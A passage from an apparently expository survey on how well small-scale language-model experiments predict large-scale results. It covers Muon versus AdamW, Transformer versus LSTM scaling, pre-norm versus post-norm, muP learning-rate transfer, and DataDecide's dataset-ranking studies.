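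Muon also had the lower training loss in both comparisons. The reversal that Wen and colleagues predicted for 7 billion parameters didn't appear, but the conditions differed. Nvidia's models were trained on about 1,000 and 125 tokens per active parameter, and Wen and colleagues had found that more data favors matrix-based optimizers. Khona and colleagues don't convert their results into a compute-equivalent gain, and they set Muon's learning rate by Moonshot's scaling rule instead of tuning each optimizer separately. Their runs therefore suggest that Muon still helps at this scale, but don't show how much.

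The optimizers differed most clearly in how well they handled large batches. A larger batch lets more chips work on the same update, so training can finish sooner, but beyond a certain size each token contributes less. Nvidia's AdamW baseline used 25 million tokens per batch. With larger batches, AdamW became unstable or learned less from each token, while Muon and a related optimizer called SOAP kept working with up to 100 million tokens per batch. Khona and colleagues suspect that gradients in very large batches contain too little noise for AdamW's average of squared gradients to stay well calibrated.

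Batch size may also explain a disagreement among small-scale results. In a 2025 benchmark by Semenov and colleagues, two optimizers related to AdamW beat Muon. Wen and colleagues point out that the most thoroughly tuned of those experiments used at most 100,000 tokens per batch, while their own used at least 400,000. Small batches suit researchers with only a few chips, who will underestimate Muon's advantage if it depends on large batches. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion, finding that Muon offered better combinations of compute and training time than AdamW. It also recommends Muon as a "drop-in replacement", which was optimistic given the attention problem that Moonshot reported two months later.

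Gains measured in tokens can disappear when measured in training time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compares Muon and AdamW on two small language models and two image classifiers, starting each pair of runs from the same initial parameters. Measured by training time, AdamW did better on the language models and Muon did better on the image classifiers. The reference version of Muon spent more than half of the training time on the optimizer step.

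That share should be much smaller in a large run. The arithmetic for a Muon update doesn't depend on the number of tokens in the batch, while the rest of the training arithmetic grows in proportion to it. With five rounds of multiplication, the overhead is at most about 5m/B, where m is the shorter side of the matrix and B is the number of tokens per batch. For Llama 3 405B, a Meta model trained on batches of 16 million tokens, the overhead is 0.5%. *Dion* (2025) cites the same figure but warns that the real overhead was higher, because existing software made many chips repeat the same calculation. So Muon's gain measured in tokens could shrink with scale while its gain measured in hours grows, as long as engineers divide the work well among the chips.

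Khona and colleagues also documented a fault in SOAP that researchers would have missed in a small test. SOAP rotates the gradients into a more convenient set of directions before applying an AdamW-like update. To save time, the standard version recalculates those directions only every ten steps or so, and leaves out the latest gradient when it does. At 621 million parameters, the outdated directions made the loss oscillate, but the oscillations died down and the model converged. At 8 billion parameters, training diverged. Recalculating the directions at every step with the current gradient removed the loss spikes.

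Many developers have settled on Muon. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* describes a recipe shared by recent large open models, with Muon for the matrices and a weight decay of around 0.1. Their choice is some evidence in Muon's favor, since these developers pay for the training runs, but they may also be copying one another.

### A gain that grew: the Transformer over the LSTM

Before the Transformer appeared in 2017, the leading network for language was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads text one token at a time and carries a fixed-size summary forward. A Transformer lets each token draw directly on all the earlier ones. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of small sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformer and 20.5 million for the LSTM, and fitted a power law to each:

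| Network | Exponent of loss against compute |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 |
| Transformer with the original 2017 components | 0.089 |
| Transformer with modern components | 0.093 |

At a loss of 3.4 above the irreducible level, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer. At a stricter threshold of 2.5, it needed 29 times as much. Extending the trend to the compute developers typically used in 2017 gives a gain of about 77 times.

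These figures follow from the formula for f(C). With p = 0.067 and q = 0.093, the Transformer's gain is proportional to C^0.28, so it nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's budget.

The two Transformers have nearly the same exponent, so Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from the newer components as constant. They also found little difference in exponent between SGD and AdamW. But a constant gain is an approximation when compute increases by a large factor. If the small gap between 0.089 and 0.093 were real and persisted, it would multiply the gain by 1.8 over a millionfold increase in compute.

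The researchers used these fits to explain an earlier estimate, by Ho and colleagues, that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The fits account for a 3,360-fold gain at 2023 compute levels. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from the move to Transformers and the Chinchilla correction, whose benefits both grow with compute. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same innovations together improve efficiency only about 20-fold, so a university group training tiny models would have seen little of the progress that the largest companies saw.

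### Gains that do not multiply

Gundlach and colleagues also changed individual components in a Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters. Every change gave less than a twofold gain:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU (the function applied inside each layer) | 1.17 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| Normalization before instead of after each layer's main operation | 1.87 |
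| AdamW instead of SGD | 1.67 |
| A different learning-rate schedule | under 1.05 |

Multiplying such figures overestimated the combined gain in two comparisons. When the researchers added the modern components back to the 2017-style Transformer all at once, multiplication predicted a gain of 3.55, but the measured gain was 1.33. For the whole step from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9.

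They compare this to fitting the engine of a Ford Model T into a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T, because its other parts weren't designed for that engine. Judging the modern engine by this swap would give it too much credit. Similarly, removing one component from a finished design can do more damage than the component's own contribution would suggest.

The size of the shortfall depends on the estimation method. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from fitted scaling curves. From individual training runs, Gundlach and colleagues get 2.7 and 5.9, which are still below the multiplied predictions, although 2.7 is much closer to 3.55 than 1.33 is.

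A laboratory that approves ten ideas with a 1.1-fold gain each may therefore get much less than the 2.6-fold gain found by multiplying them. It also has to test the ideas together, and repeat the test whenever a major component changes. The best optimizer, for instance, depends on the network. Developers of LSTMs mostly preferred SGD or another older method to Adam, AdamW's predecessor. Nvidia's engineers found a similar dependence within a single model, where one kind of layer trained better with AdamW and they used Muon for the rest.

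### Why the extrapolated gains are uncertain

These Transformer and LSTM experiments were tiny. The largest LSTM run used about 10¹⁷ FLOP by the 6ND rule. According to the fitted curve, an LSTM needs about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to reach the stricter loss threshold, so even the 29-fold gain seems to depend on some extrapolation. The estimate for 2023 extends the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, about five orders of magnitude beyond the data.

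When Gundlach and colleagues widened or narrowed the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25%, keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain, originally 3,360, ranged from 485 to about 36,000. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale in every version they tried, so the direction of the result is much more certain than its size.

The LSTM may also have had worse settings than the Transformer. The researchers tuned its learning rate at each size by the same procedure, tried one and two layers, and dropped a standard setting that made it worse. But people have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, and nobody has made a comparable effort for LSTMs. Better settings could reduce the gap or even change the slope, just as better tuning changed OpenAI's exponent for model size. All the models read passages of only 128 tokens, too short to show how either network handles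 a long document.

### Adopting too much and dropping too early

A laboratory that tests ideas on small models can adopt one whose gain later vanishes. If Wen and colleagues' trend is right, Muon looks well worth using at 130 million parameters but hardly worth the effort at 1.2 billion. By the time the laboratory trains the larger model, its engineers may have rewritten their software to keep matrices whole, and Muon may have introduced instabilities. The experiment ladder offers some protection against this.

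The opposite mistake is to drop an idea whose gain would have grown. A hypothetical change might need 25% more compute than the old method at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so that f is 0.8. If its gain grew as fast as the Transformer's did, it would reach a factor of 38 at 10²⁴ FLOP, but almost any laboratory would have rejected it after the first test. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of such algorithms without naming one. If they exist, the usual procedure is badly suited to finding them, because only ideas that pass the first test on the ladder get a second. A wrong rejection therefore leads to no later failure that would prompt anyone to look again.

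Testing every idea at several sizes and comparing slopes would help avoid both mistakes. It needn't take much compute, since Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight older graphics chips. But slopes are sensitive to tuning, data and batch size, so a team that trusts them too readily can still choose badly. In 2025, a laboratory that relied on the fitted trend for Muon would have dropped it before reaching 7 billion parameters. Nvidia's larger runs suggest that this would have been a mistake, at least for anyone training with very large batches.

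## Where to put normalization layers: what tiny models can settle

Researchers took nearly three years to agree on where a Transformer's normalization layers should go. In 2026, Lourie and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, tried to recover the answer using models with at most 134 million parameters. They mostly succeeded, and they also measured how much tuning a small experiment needs for its results to be meaningful.

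### Two places for the same operation

Each layer of a Transformer has two sublayers: an attention step and a small feed-forward network that processes every token separately. Each sublayer adds its output to the token's list of numbers through a residual connection. Layer normalization keeps the size of these numbers under control. For a list x with mean x̄ and standard deviation s, it computes

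$$\mathrm{LN}(x)_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i-\bar{x}}{s} + b_i$$

where the model learns the scale g and the shift b. With g = 1 and b = 0, the list (2, 4, 6, 8) becomes (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34), and so does (20, 40, 60, 80).

The original Transformer of 2017 normalized after the addition, an arrangement known as post-norm. With F standing for the sublayer, the update is

$$x \leftarrow \mathrm{LN}(x + F(x))$$

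Pre-norm, which other researchers introduced in 2018, normalizes only the sublayer's input:

$$x \leftarrow x + F(\mathrm{LN}(x))$$

It also needs one more normalization at the end of the stack.

Pre-norm leaves the residual path untouched, while post-norm rescales the signal on it at every sublayer. Nguyen and Salazar (2019), in *Transformers without Tears*, suspected that this rescaling had caused earlier training failures, because its effect compounds with depth. If each step shrank the signal by 10%, 28% of it would remain after 12 sublayers but less than 0.2% after 60. Hyper-connections later had the opposite problem, with the signal growing by compounding across layers.

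### Why it took three years

Nguyen and Salazar compared the two placements on translation. They scored the results in BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Test | Post-norm | Pre-norm |
|---|---|---|
| Five small datasets, average | 28.20 | 28.48 |
| English to Vietnamese, default initial weights | fails | 28.73 |
| English to Vietnamese, smaller initial weights | 28.20 | 28.44 |
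| English to Vietnamese, six layers, no warmup | fails | 28.32 |
| English to German, large dataset | 27.58 | 26.83 |

Post-norm failed on English-to-Vietnamese translation with the default initial weights, but it did almost as well as pre-norm when the initial attention weights were reduced by about a third. A researcher who tried only the default would have blamed the architecture for a failure caused by the initial weights.

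On the largest dataset, shown in the last row, post-norm was better by 0.75 points, which surprised Nguyen and Salazar, and they had no firm explanation. Anyone extrapolating from these results in 2019 would have concluded that pre-norm suited small datasets and post-norm suited large ones, the opposite of what language-model developers went on to do.

Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) gave a reason to prefer pre-norm in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*. They proved that in a simplified Transformer at the start of training, post-norm produces large gradients near the output layer, while pre-norm's gradients are well behaved. Using a high learning rate with such large gradients makes training unstable, so post-norm models need a warmup.

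In experiments on German-to-English translation, post-norm training was sensitive to warmup and learning rate. A post-norm model reached about 34 BLEU with a warmup of 4,000 updates and 8.45 without any. With 500 updates of warmup, it scored 31.16 at one learning rate and 2.77 at twice that rate. Pre-norm models trained without warmup reached comparable scores in less time.

Pre-norm then became standard in GPT-3 and most later language models, according to *SpanNorm* (2026). The choice between pre-norm and post-norm had stayed open so long partly because pre-norm's advantage is clearest in deep models, which cost more to train, and partly because post-norm's results depended heavily on other settings.

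### How many settings to try

Lourie and colleagues trained Llama-style models at seven sizes, from 4 million to 268 million parameters, on web pages filtered for educational content. For each run, they drew the values of seven hyperparameters at random: the batch size, the learning rate, the length of the warmup, the weight decay, two averaging constants in AdamW, and a constant in the position encoding. The ranges were wide, with the learning rate, for example, falling anywhere between 0.00001 and 0.1.

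They tried more than 800 combinations at each of the four smallest model sizes, 128 at each of the next two, and 64 at the largest. They then fitted scaling laws to the models with up to 34 million parameters and checked the laws' predictions against the larger models.

Trying 4 or 16 combinations per size gave no usable law, 64 gave a clear law that extrapolated poorly, and 256 gave an accurate one. Predictions based on the whole search were typically off by about 0.0045 bits per character at 268 million parameters. Bits per character is a measure of loss that doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

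Other choices mattered less. Six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable laws. Tuning separately for each training length halved the squared prediction error, and letting the learning rate decay cut it by 98%, but the law was recognizable without either.

Small models need so many attempts because fewer settings work for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random attempts would all miss this range 72% of the time at the smaller size and 27% at the larger. A researcher needs about sixteen attempts at 4 million parameters to do as well as four at 134 million.

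Even reaching that zone isn't enough to compare ideas. At roughly four characters per token, 0.1 bits per character is a difference in loss of almost 0.3 per token, more than ten times the 0.021 by which DeepSeek's repaired hyper-connections improved the loss of its 27B model.

Lourie and colleagues describe the tuning problem with a simple model. Near the best settings, the loss rises quadratically as the settings move away, but only along a few directions. If there are k such directions, and one ignores random variation between runs, the best of M random attempts misses the optimum by an amount that shrinks in proportion to

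$$M^{-2/k}$$

In their example, reaching the same precision takes about 14 attempts when k is 1, 100 when k is 2, and 858 when k is 3. They estimate that k falls to 1 as models grow, although each run nominally has at least seven hyperparameters.

Part of this difference may come from the search itself. The largest batch the search allowed contains about 4 million tokens. A 4-million-parameter model had seen 134 million tokens by the end of its main training phase, so at that batch size it got only 32 updates, while the 134-million-parameter model got 1,024. Some combinations therefore gave the smallest models too few updates to train well, as OpenAI's fixed batch size did for its smallest models in 2020. A laboratory that already knows roughly which settings suit each size could search a narrower range and might need far fewer than 256 attempts.

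### How poor tuning misleads

Settings that suit an established design can disadvantage a new one, as they did in some optimizer comparisons. The risk is greater in small models, where fewer settings come close to the best loss.

A badly tuned small model also makes a method appear to improve faster with scale than it does. When researchers fit a straight line to the log losses of four model sizes, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and extend it one step to a larger model, the predicted log loss is a weighted sum of the four measured log losses. The weights are −½, 0, ½ and 1 from smallest to largest, so if bad settings raise the smallest model's loss by 4%, the large model's predicted loss falls by about 2%.

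The weights also suggest how to divide a tuning budget. Lourie and colleagues calculate that a laboratory should make many low-compute attempts at the smallest size and use most of its compute on a few runs at the largest, where an error affects the prediction most. They haven't yet tried this plan in practice.

### Pre-norm against post-norm, again

They trained pre-norm and post-norm models at 4, 34 and 134 million parameters. For pre-norm, they tried 128 combinations of settings at each size. Post-norm is harder to tune, so they tried about 512 combinations at the two smaller sizes and 128 at the largest. They also varied the shape of the networks, from 2 to 48 layers, so that even tiny models could be deep. All this took about as much compute as four or five training runs at 1 billion parameters.

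Before comparing the losses, the researchers checked whether their search had come close to the best settings. The distribution of pre-norm losses readily took the shape their quadratic model predicts, but the post-norm distribution did so only among the very best runs. As the models grew, pre-norm runs clustered near the best loss, while many post-norm runs stayed near a worse one.

They also checked that loss was a fair measure of ability. On several simple question-answering tests, pre-norm and post-norm models with equal loss had similar accuracy.

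Pre-norm had lower loss than post-norm at equal compute over the range tested. Beyond that range, the predicted ranking depends on how the curves are fitted. Pre-norm stays ahead if the fit assumes the same irreducible loss for both architectures, but post-norm eventually overtakes it if the fit allows each its own.

One reason to prefer the shared version is that the irreducible loss is supposed to reflect how unpredictable the text is, and both architectures are trained on the same text. But a fitted constant can also reflect limits of the network or its training, which could differ between the architectures. We can't tell from the data which version is right, because the models are too small for their losses to have begun levelling off. Lourie and colleagues found that estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely when they refitted one law to different samples of runs.

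They favor pre-norm anyway, because it was easier to tune at every stage and scaled better where the measurements are most reliable. This is sensible for a laboratory, since a design that might win with perfect settings is of little use if nobody can find those settings. But they knew the accepted answer in advance. A team facing an open question would have had the same two extrapolations and no way to check which was right.

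The preference for pre-norm is not as settled as it sounds. *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) describes an early method that made post-norm training converge and gave better results than pre-norm. In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, Chen and Wei (2026) replaced the residual path with one that weights the old signal against the new. Their modified post-norm model, from ByteDance, beat pre-norm at every depth they tried from 64 to 1,024 layers. They attribute the original post-norm's failures to gradients that vanish as they pass back through a deep network. This is compatible with the large gradients that Xiong and colleagues found near the output.

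Chen and Wei's stability test used the same high learning rate for both designs, so it doesn't show how pre-norm would perform with its own best settings. Still, their result makes the extrapolation in which post-norm wins harder to dismiss.

### Carrying settings to a wider model

A laboratory that tunes its small models thoroughly still has to set the learning rate of the large one. In the standard setup, the best learning rate falls as a model gets wider, meaning that the list of numbers for each token gets longer. To address this, Yang, Hu and colleagues proposed maximal update parametrization (muP), which they applied to language models in *Tensor Programs V* (2022).

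The problem comes from many small weight changes adding up. Each output of a hidden layer is a weighted sum of its inputs, and AdamW changes every weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. Because these changes all respond to the same inputs, their effects on the output tend to accumulate instead of cancelling.

If the inputs are about 1 in size and the learning rate is 0.001, one update to a layer with 256 inputs can change an output by up to 0.256. With 4,096 inputs, the same learning rate can change it by up to 4.096, which is 16 times as much and may be enough to wreck training. muP divides the learning rate of the hidden matrices by 16, to 0.0000625, which brings the maximum change back to 0.256.

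If the learning rate were cut to one sixteenth everywhere, the embeddings would barely learn. An embedding is a list of numbers that the model looks up for a token. The lookup involves no sum over the width, so the embedding's updates don't grow as the model gets wider. muP therefore leaves the embeddings' learning rate at 0.001. It also lowers the last layer's learning rate, starts that layer with smaller weights, and changes how the attention logits scale. One tuned base learning rate can then serve models of many widths.

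With the standard setup, the best learning rate for a simple image classifier shifted by about a factor of ten between widths of 256 and 8,192. Under muP, the best learning rate at width 128 was also the best at 8,192. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) explains this mathematically for deep linear networks, which lack the nonlinear steps of real models. As such a network widens, its best learning rate approaches a constant above zero under muP but falls towards zero in the standard setup.

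Yang and colleagues also tested muP on BERT, an earlier Google language model. They tried 256 combinations of settings on a 13-million-parameter version and copied the best to the 350-million-parameter version. The larger model's loss was 1.683, compared with 1.731 for a well-tuned baseline. Copying settings without muP made training diverge.

Their largest test transferred settings from a 40-million-parameter model to a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. The tuning took 7% as much compute as the large training run. The larger model reached a loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a version they retrained with OpenAI's original settings. It scored about as well as a GPT-3 model twice its size.

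This comparison had two flaws. The retrained baseline mistakenly used a different method for representing positions in the text. The muP model also kept diverging in the usual 16-bit number format, so the researchers trained it in 32-bit, but they lacked the resources to retrain the baseline the same way. muP clearly found good settings with little compute, but these differences may explain some of the improvement.

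muP doesn't cover everything. Yang and colleagues did not expect weight decay to transfer, since the best amount depends on the data as well as the model. Settings transferred across depth only with pre-norm, and even then the best size for the initial weights did not. In *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026), a learning rate chosen on a narrow image model with 12 layers worked for wider models but was apparently too high for a much deeper one.

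Weight decay may be responsible for much of the learning-rate transfer credited to muP. In *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) found that muP's assumptions hold only briefly at the start of language-model training. After that, they say, weight decay keeps the updates stable across widths, and muP acts mainly as an extra warmup. AdamW shrinks the weights at each step in proportion to the learning rate times the weight decay, so dividing the learning rate by 16 also makes the shrinkage 16 times weaker unless the engineer raises the weight decay to compensate. Kosson and colleagues say their finding explains why muP works well only with such a correction.

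Later researchers have extended muP to deeper models and tried it on mixture-of-experts models, according to *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026). *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) reports that the largest empirical study of muP on ordinary Transformers reached 10 billion parameters, far fewer than in the largest models laboratories now train.

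Lourie and colleagues think many methods of transferring settings work reasonably well because large models perform well across a wide range of settings. The failures without muP suggest some caution, since a large model may work with a greater share of all possible settings and still perform poorly with the particular ones that suited a small model.

### Does poor tuning explain failed transfer?

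Lourie and colleagues argue that small experiments have a bad reputation because they were poorly tuned, not because the models were small. The history of OpenAI's scaling law partly supports this, since Porian and colleagues found that poor settings had distorted the smallest runs.

The two groups seem to disagree about whether it matters how researchers count parameters because they measured different things. Lourie and colleagues checked whether a law predicts the loss. Porian and colleagues checked whether it gives the right model size, and found that leaving the last layer out of the count made the answer much worse. A law can predict the loss well and still give the wrong model size, as OpenAI's did.

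Some gains also change with scale even after careful tuning, as Muon's did in the tests by Wen and colleagues.

The argument is harder to make for training instabilities, but *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers it some support. The researchers raised the learning rate in small models and reproduced instabilities known from large runs. The remedies used in the large runs also worked in the small models. By tracking how the sizes of internal signals and gradients changed with scale, they could predict an instability before it appeared in two cases.

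That approach works best when researchers already know what they are looking for. Researchers discovered the surge in hyper-connections, Moonshot's exploding attention logits and SOAP's divergence in models with billions of parameters. Lourie and colleagues' largest model had 268 million parameters and trained on about 11 billion tokens. They also fit their laws to the best run at each size, which is almost by definition one that stayed stable. A perfectly tuned scaling law could therefore predict a large model's loss without indicating that the training run will fail.

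Their method also stops working when the models being compared learn from different mixes of text. It uses lower loss as a sign of a more capable model, but a model trained on repetitive or simple text can have a very low loss and be less useful. Lourie and colleagues therefore recommend their method for changes to the model and say that small experiments still have limited power to predict which data will work best at large scale.

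## DataDecide: choosing among 25 datasets from cheap, noisy tests

A model's loss can mislead when the training text differs, so researchers comparing datasets usually rely on tests of ability instead. Small models do badly on many of those tests, and random variation can hide the differences between the models. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a laboratory would choose the right dataset from small models' scores on such tests. Its results can also be used to estimate roughly how many ideas a laboratory should test and how far it should trust the winner.

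### Twenty-five recipes at fourteen sizes

The researchers, most of them at the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, compared 25 data recipes, each a collection of text plus a way of processing it. Some were well-known public collections of web pages, such as C4 and FineWeb. Others modified these by applying a stricter quality filter, removing all the code or all the Reddit posts, or mixing two collections in different proportions.

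DataDecide trained models on every recipe at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with 100 tokens per parameter. It used three random seeds for each combination of recipe and size, which set the starting parameters and the order of the data. Training all 1,050 models took about 820,000 GPU hours on Nvidia H100s. For some recipes, the scores of 1-billion-parameter models that differed only in their seed had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points on most tests.

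The reference ranking came from the 1-billion-parameter models. For each recipe, the researchers averaged accuracy over ten multiple-choice benchmarks and three seeds. For every pair of recipes, they then checked whether a smaller model's results favored the same recipe. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs on which the two model sizes agree, and guessing would give 50%.

Models with 150 million parameters got about 80% of the 300 possible pairs right, or roughly 240. By the 6ND rule, each of these runs takes about 2% of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter run, so testing all 25 recipes once takes about half the compute of training one model of that larger size.

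Earlier researchers had usually checked their methods by training one large model on the chosen data and showing that the model was good. As with Gopher, that doesn't show whether a rejected option would have been better. Finding out required 75 large runs, which is why the large models in *DataDecide* aren't very large. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's final run used nearly 14,000 times as much compute as one of them. An accuracy of 80% across a fiftyfold increase in compute is weak evidence of what happens over a gap that wide.

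Decision accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of compute, and a partly trained larger model was as informative as a fully trained smaller one that had used the same amount. The compute needed varied greatly by benchmark. Results on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, could be predicted with a hundred-thousandth of the target compute, while BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, gave almost no useful signal until the large runs were under way.

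### Better measures than counting right answers

Accuracy records only whether a model's top answer is correct, so it can miss real improvements. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 10% and a better dataset raises this to 20%. If a wrong answer still has 30%, both models get the question wrong and their accuracy is the same. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) also describes benchmark accuracy at small scale as noisy or at chance, and adds that loss on generic text is a poor guide to later performance.

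Magnusson and colleagues tried four continuous measures in place of accuracy. At small scale, the two best were the probability of the correct answer and the total probability of all the listed answers. The second seems a surprising choice because it includes the wrong answers, but the researchers suggest that a model that gives even those high probability may have been trained on more text about the subject.

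With these measures, decision accuracy passed 80% on several benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag (a test of choosing sensible endings), using 0.01% of the target compute, about enough to fully train one 10-million-parameter model per recipe. On HumanEval, the programming test from OpenAI's GPT-4 predictions, decision accuracy rose from near chance to about 80%. The advantage over plain accuracy faded as the small runs approached the size of the large ones, and by the last tenfold increase in compute, plain accuracy tended to do better.

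For two mathematics benchmarks, the small models' predictions of which dataset was better stayed near chance, whichever measure the researchers used to score those models. The predictions improved only when the researchers also scored the large models by the probability they assigned to correct answers, instead of by whether they answered correctly. Whether that counts as success depends on what the laboratory wants, since users care whether the answer is right.

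### Ranking against fitted curves

The simplest way to use small runs is to rank the recipes at one size and assume that the order holds. The alternative is to train several sizes on each recipe, fit a scaling law, and compare the extrapolated scores. Magnusson and colleagues used a two-step version, which first predicts the loss L from compute C and then the accuracy from the loss:

$$L(C) = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}} + E, \qquad \mathrm{Acc}(L) = \frac{a}{1+e^{-k(L-L_0)}} + b$$

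The second curve is S-shaped, because accuracy starts near chance, climbs, and levels off. All the constants come from the fit.

DataDecide tested eight variants of scaling-law extrapolation, and none made better decisions than simply ranking the datasets by their small-scale results with the same compute. The standard variant's predictions were off by 3.1 percentage points on average, even when fitted to every model size below 1 billion parameters. A more flexible variant, with separate terms for parameters and tokens, was off by 65 points. All the models had the same ratio of tokens to parameters, so the data gave little basis for separating the two effects.

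Fitting a curve takes more compute than ranking, because each recipe must be trained at three or more sizes. It also introduces a separate error for each recipe, whereas a bias that affects all recipes equally doesn't change a simple ranking. But a simple ranking can't predict that one recipe will overtake another at a larger size. Magnusson and colleagues infer from ranking's 80% accuracy that this is fairly rare, though they also often saw trends cross and found it hard to tell real crossings from noise. A better fitting method could still outperform ranking, and they released the models partly so that others could look for one.

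### Signal and noise in a benchmark

Two things decide whether a benchmark can separate two datasets: how far apart it places them, and how much the scores jump around by chance. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, turned this into a number that a laboratory can calculate before it relies on a benchmark. If m is a model's score and m̄ the average score,

$$\text{signal} = \frac{\max_{j,k}|m_j - m_k|}{\bar m}, \qquad \text{noise} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the last } n \text{ snapshots}}{\bar m}$$

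Signal measures how widely scores differ among many models trained with similar compute, and noise measures how much one model's score varies near the end of its training run. For example, if 25 models score between 36% and 44% with an average of 40%, the signal is 8/40, or 0.2. If one model's score has a standard deviation of 0.8 points over its last few snapshots, the noise is 0.8/40, or 0.02, and the signal-to-noise ratio is 10.

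Noise between snapshots can be measured without extra training. To check whether it could substitute for noise between runs, Heineman and colleagues trained ten models with different starting parameters and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks that varied more between snapshots also varied more between these runs, with R² values of 0.82 and 0.86.

The ratio of signal to noise had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy across benchmarks, while neither signal nor noise alone predicted it well. The signal depends on only the two most extreme models, so one very bad dataset could inflate it. But the researchers tried about 20 other measures of spread, and many gave similar results.

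One way Heineman and colleagues tried to raise the ratio was to drop the noisy parts of a benchmark. MMLU has 57 subjects, and using only the 16 with the highest ratios raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points over the full set. They suspect that the noisy subjects are also badly made, because half of the 20 subjects with many labeling errors were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This is weak evidence, since about seven would be there by chance.

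Another was to average a model's score over its last few snapshots instead of using only the final one. This raised decision accuracy for the average of all 30 benchmarks from 68.9% to 71.3% when using 60-million-parameter models to predict the ranking at 1 billion parameters. On most individual benchmarks the change was less than a percentage point, but averaging snapshots requires no extra training.

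Replacing the usual score with bits per byte made the largest difference. This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. The table shows decision accuracy when 150-million-parameter models predict the ranking at 1 billion:

| Benchmark | Usual score (%) | Bits per byte (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 89.0 | 92.0 |
| HellaSwag | 74.3 | 95.3 |
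| SocialIQA (social situations) | 55.0 | 80.0 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 73.3 | 72.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.0 | 76.7 |
| Minerva MATH (harder mathematics) | 51.0 | 90.0 |
| Average of all 30 benchmarks | 77.0 | 83.7 |

The gains on mathematics need the same caution as before. Heineman and colleagues define decision accuracy with the same measure for small and large models, so the right-hand column shows how well small models predict the large models' bits per byte, but not whether they predict which large model will solve more problems.

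### When small runs rank data wrongly

Reducing noise doesn't help if the small experiment measures the wrong thing. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) finds this problem in the usual practice of training every small model with the same settings, because each dataset has its own best learning rate. In one comparison, a 125-million-parameter model did better when trained on the public DCLM collection at one learning rate, but at a slightly higher rate it did better when trained on a version with fewer repeated passages. A company tunes its large model for whichever dataset it picks, so it needs to know which dataset is best after tuning.

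Tuning every small model separately would be expensive, and Wang and colleagues suggest a cheaper remedy that sounds perverse: train the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than normal. They explain it by looking at a single update with learning rate η. The update changes the loss on the validation text by about

$$-\eta\, g_{\text{val}}\cdot g + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^{\top} H g$$

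Here g is the gradient from the training data, g_val is the gradient from the validation text, and H describes how the validation loss curves. The first term measures how well the training data moves the model in a direction that lowers validation loss. The second is usually a penalty for overshooting, and it grows with the square of the learning rate.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that at learning rate η dataset A lowers the loss by 10η − 4,000η² and dataset B by 9η − 2,000η². A lowers the loss more at η = 0.0001, but B lowers it more at η = 0.001, even though A's update direction is still better. A very low learning rate makes the second term negligible.

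They tested this on 23 recipes, tuning the large models separately for each. The rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75 at standard learning rates and above 0.92 at low ones. If the results are roughly normally distributed, these correlations correspond to decision accuracies of about 78% and 88%.

The low-rate models barely learn anything, so their scores may mostly reflect how closely the training text resembles the validation text. If so, the setup would favor the method, because ten of the 23 recipes were mixtures from the Pile, a public collection that also supplied the validation text. But the method also improved predictions on nearly all the other measures, including question-answering benchmarks. Its largest target models had 1 billion parameters, as in *DataDecide*.

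Wang and colleagues also criticize *DataDecide* for not tuning its training settings for each recipe. Magnusson and colleagues set the learning rate and batch size by a rule that depends only on model size. A recipe that happens to suit the rule could therefore win at both 150 million and 1 billion parameters, and this would count as a correct decision in the 80% figure.

Proxy models can often be much smaller than the target model and still make useful predictions. *Olmix* (2026) reports that proxies as small as 15 million parameters had a rank correlation of about 0.89 with 1-billion-parameter models, compared with 0.73 for 1-million-parameter proxies. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) finds that only very small proxies, about 370 times smaller than the target, tend to predict poorly. Some proxies were useful even though their own answers were no better than random guesses.

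The measure of success can matter more than model size. In *Domain2Vec* (2025), the ranking of mixtures of two datasets hardly changed between 83 million and 1.6 billion parameters on the same validation text, but it changed a lot from one validation text to another. *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* (2025) reports that 70-million-parameter proxies were substantially less accurate than larger ones at ranking 55 mixtures on several kinds of text at once.

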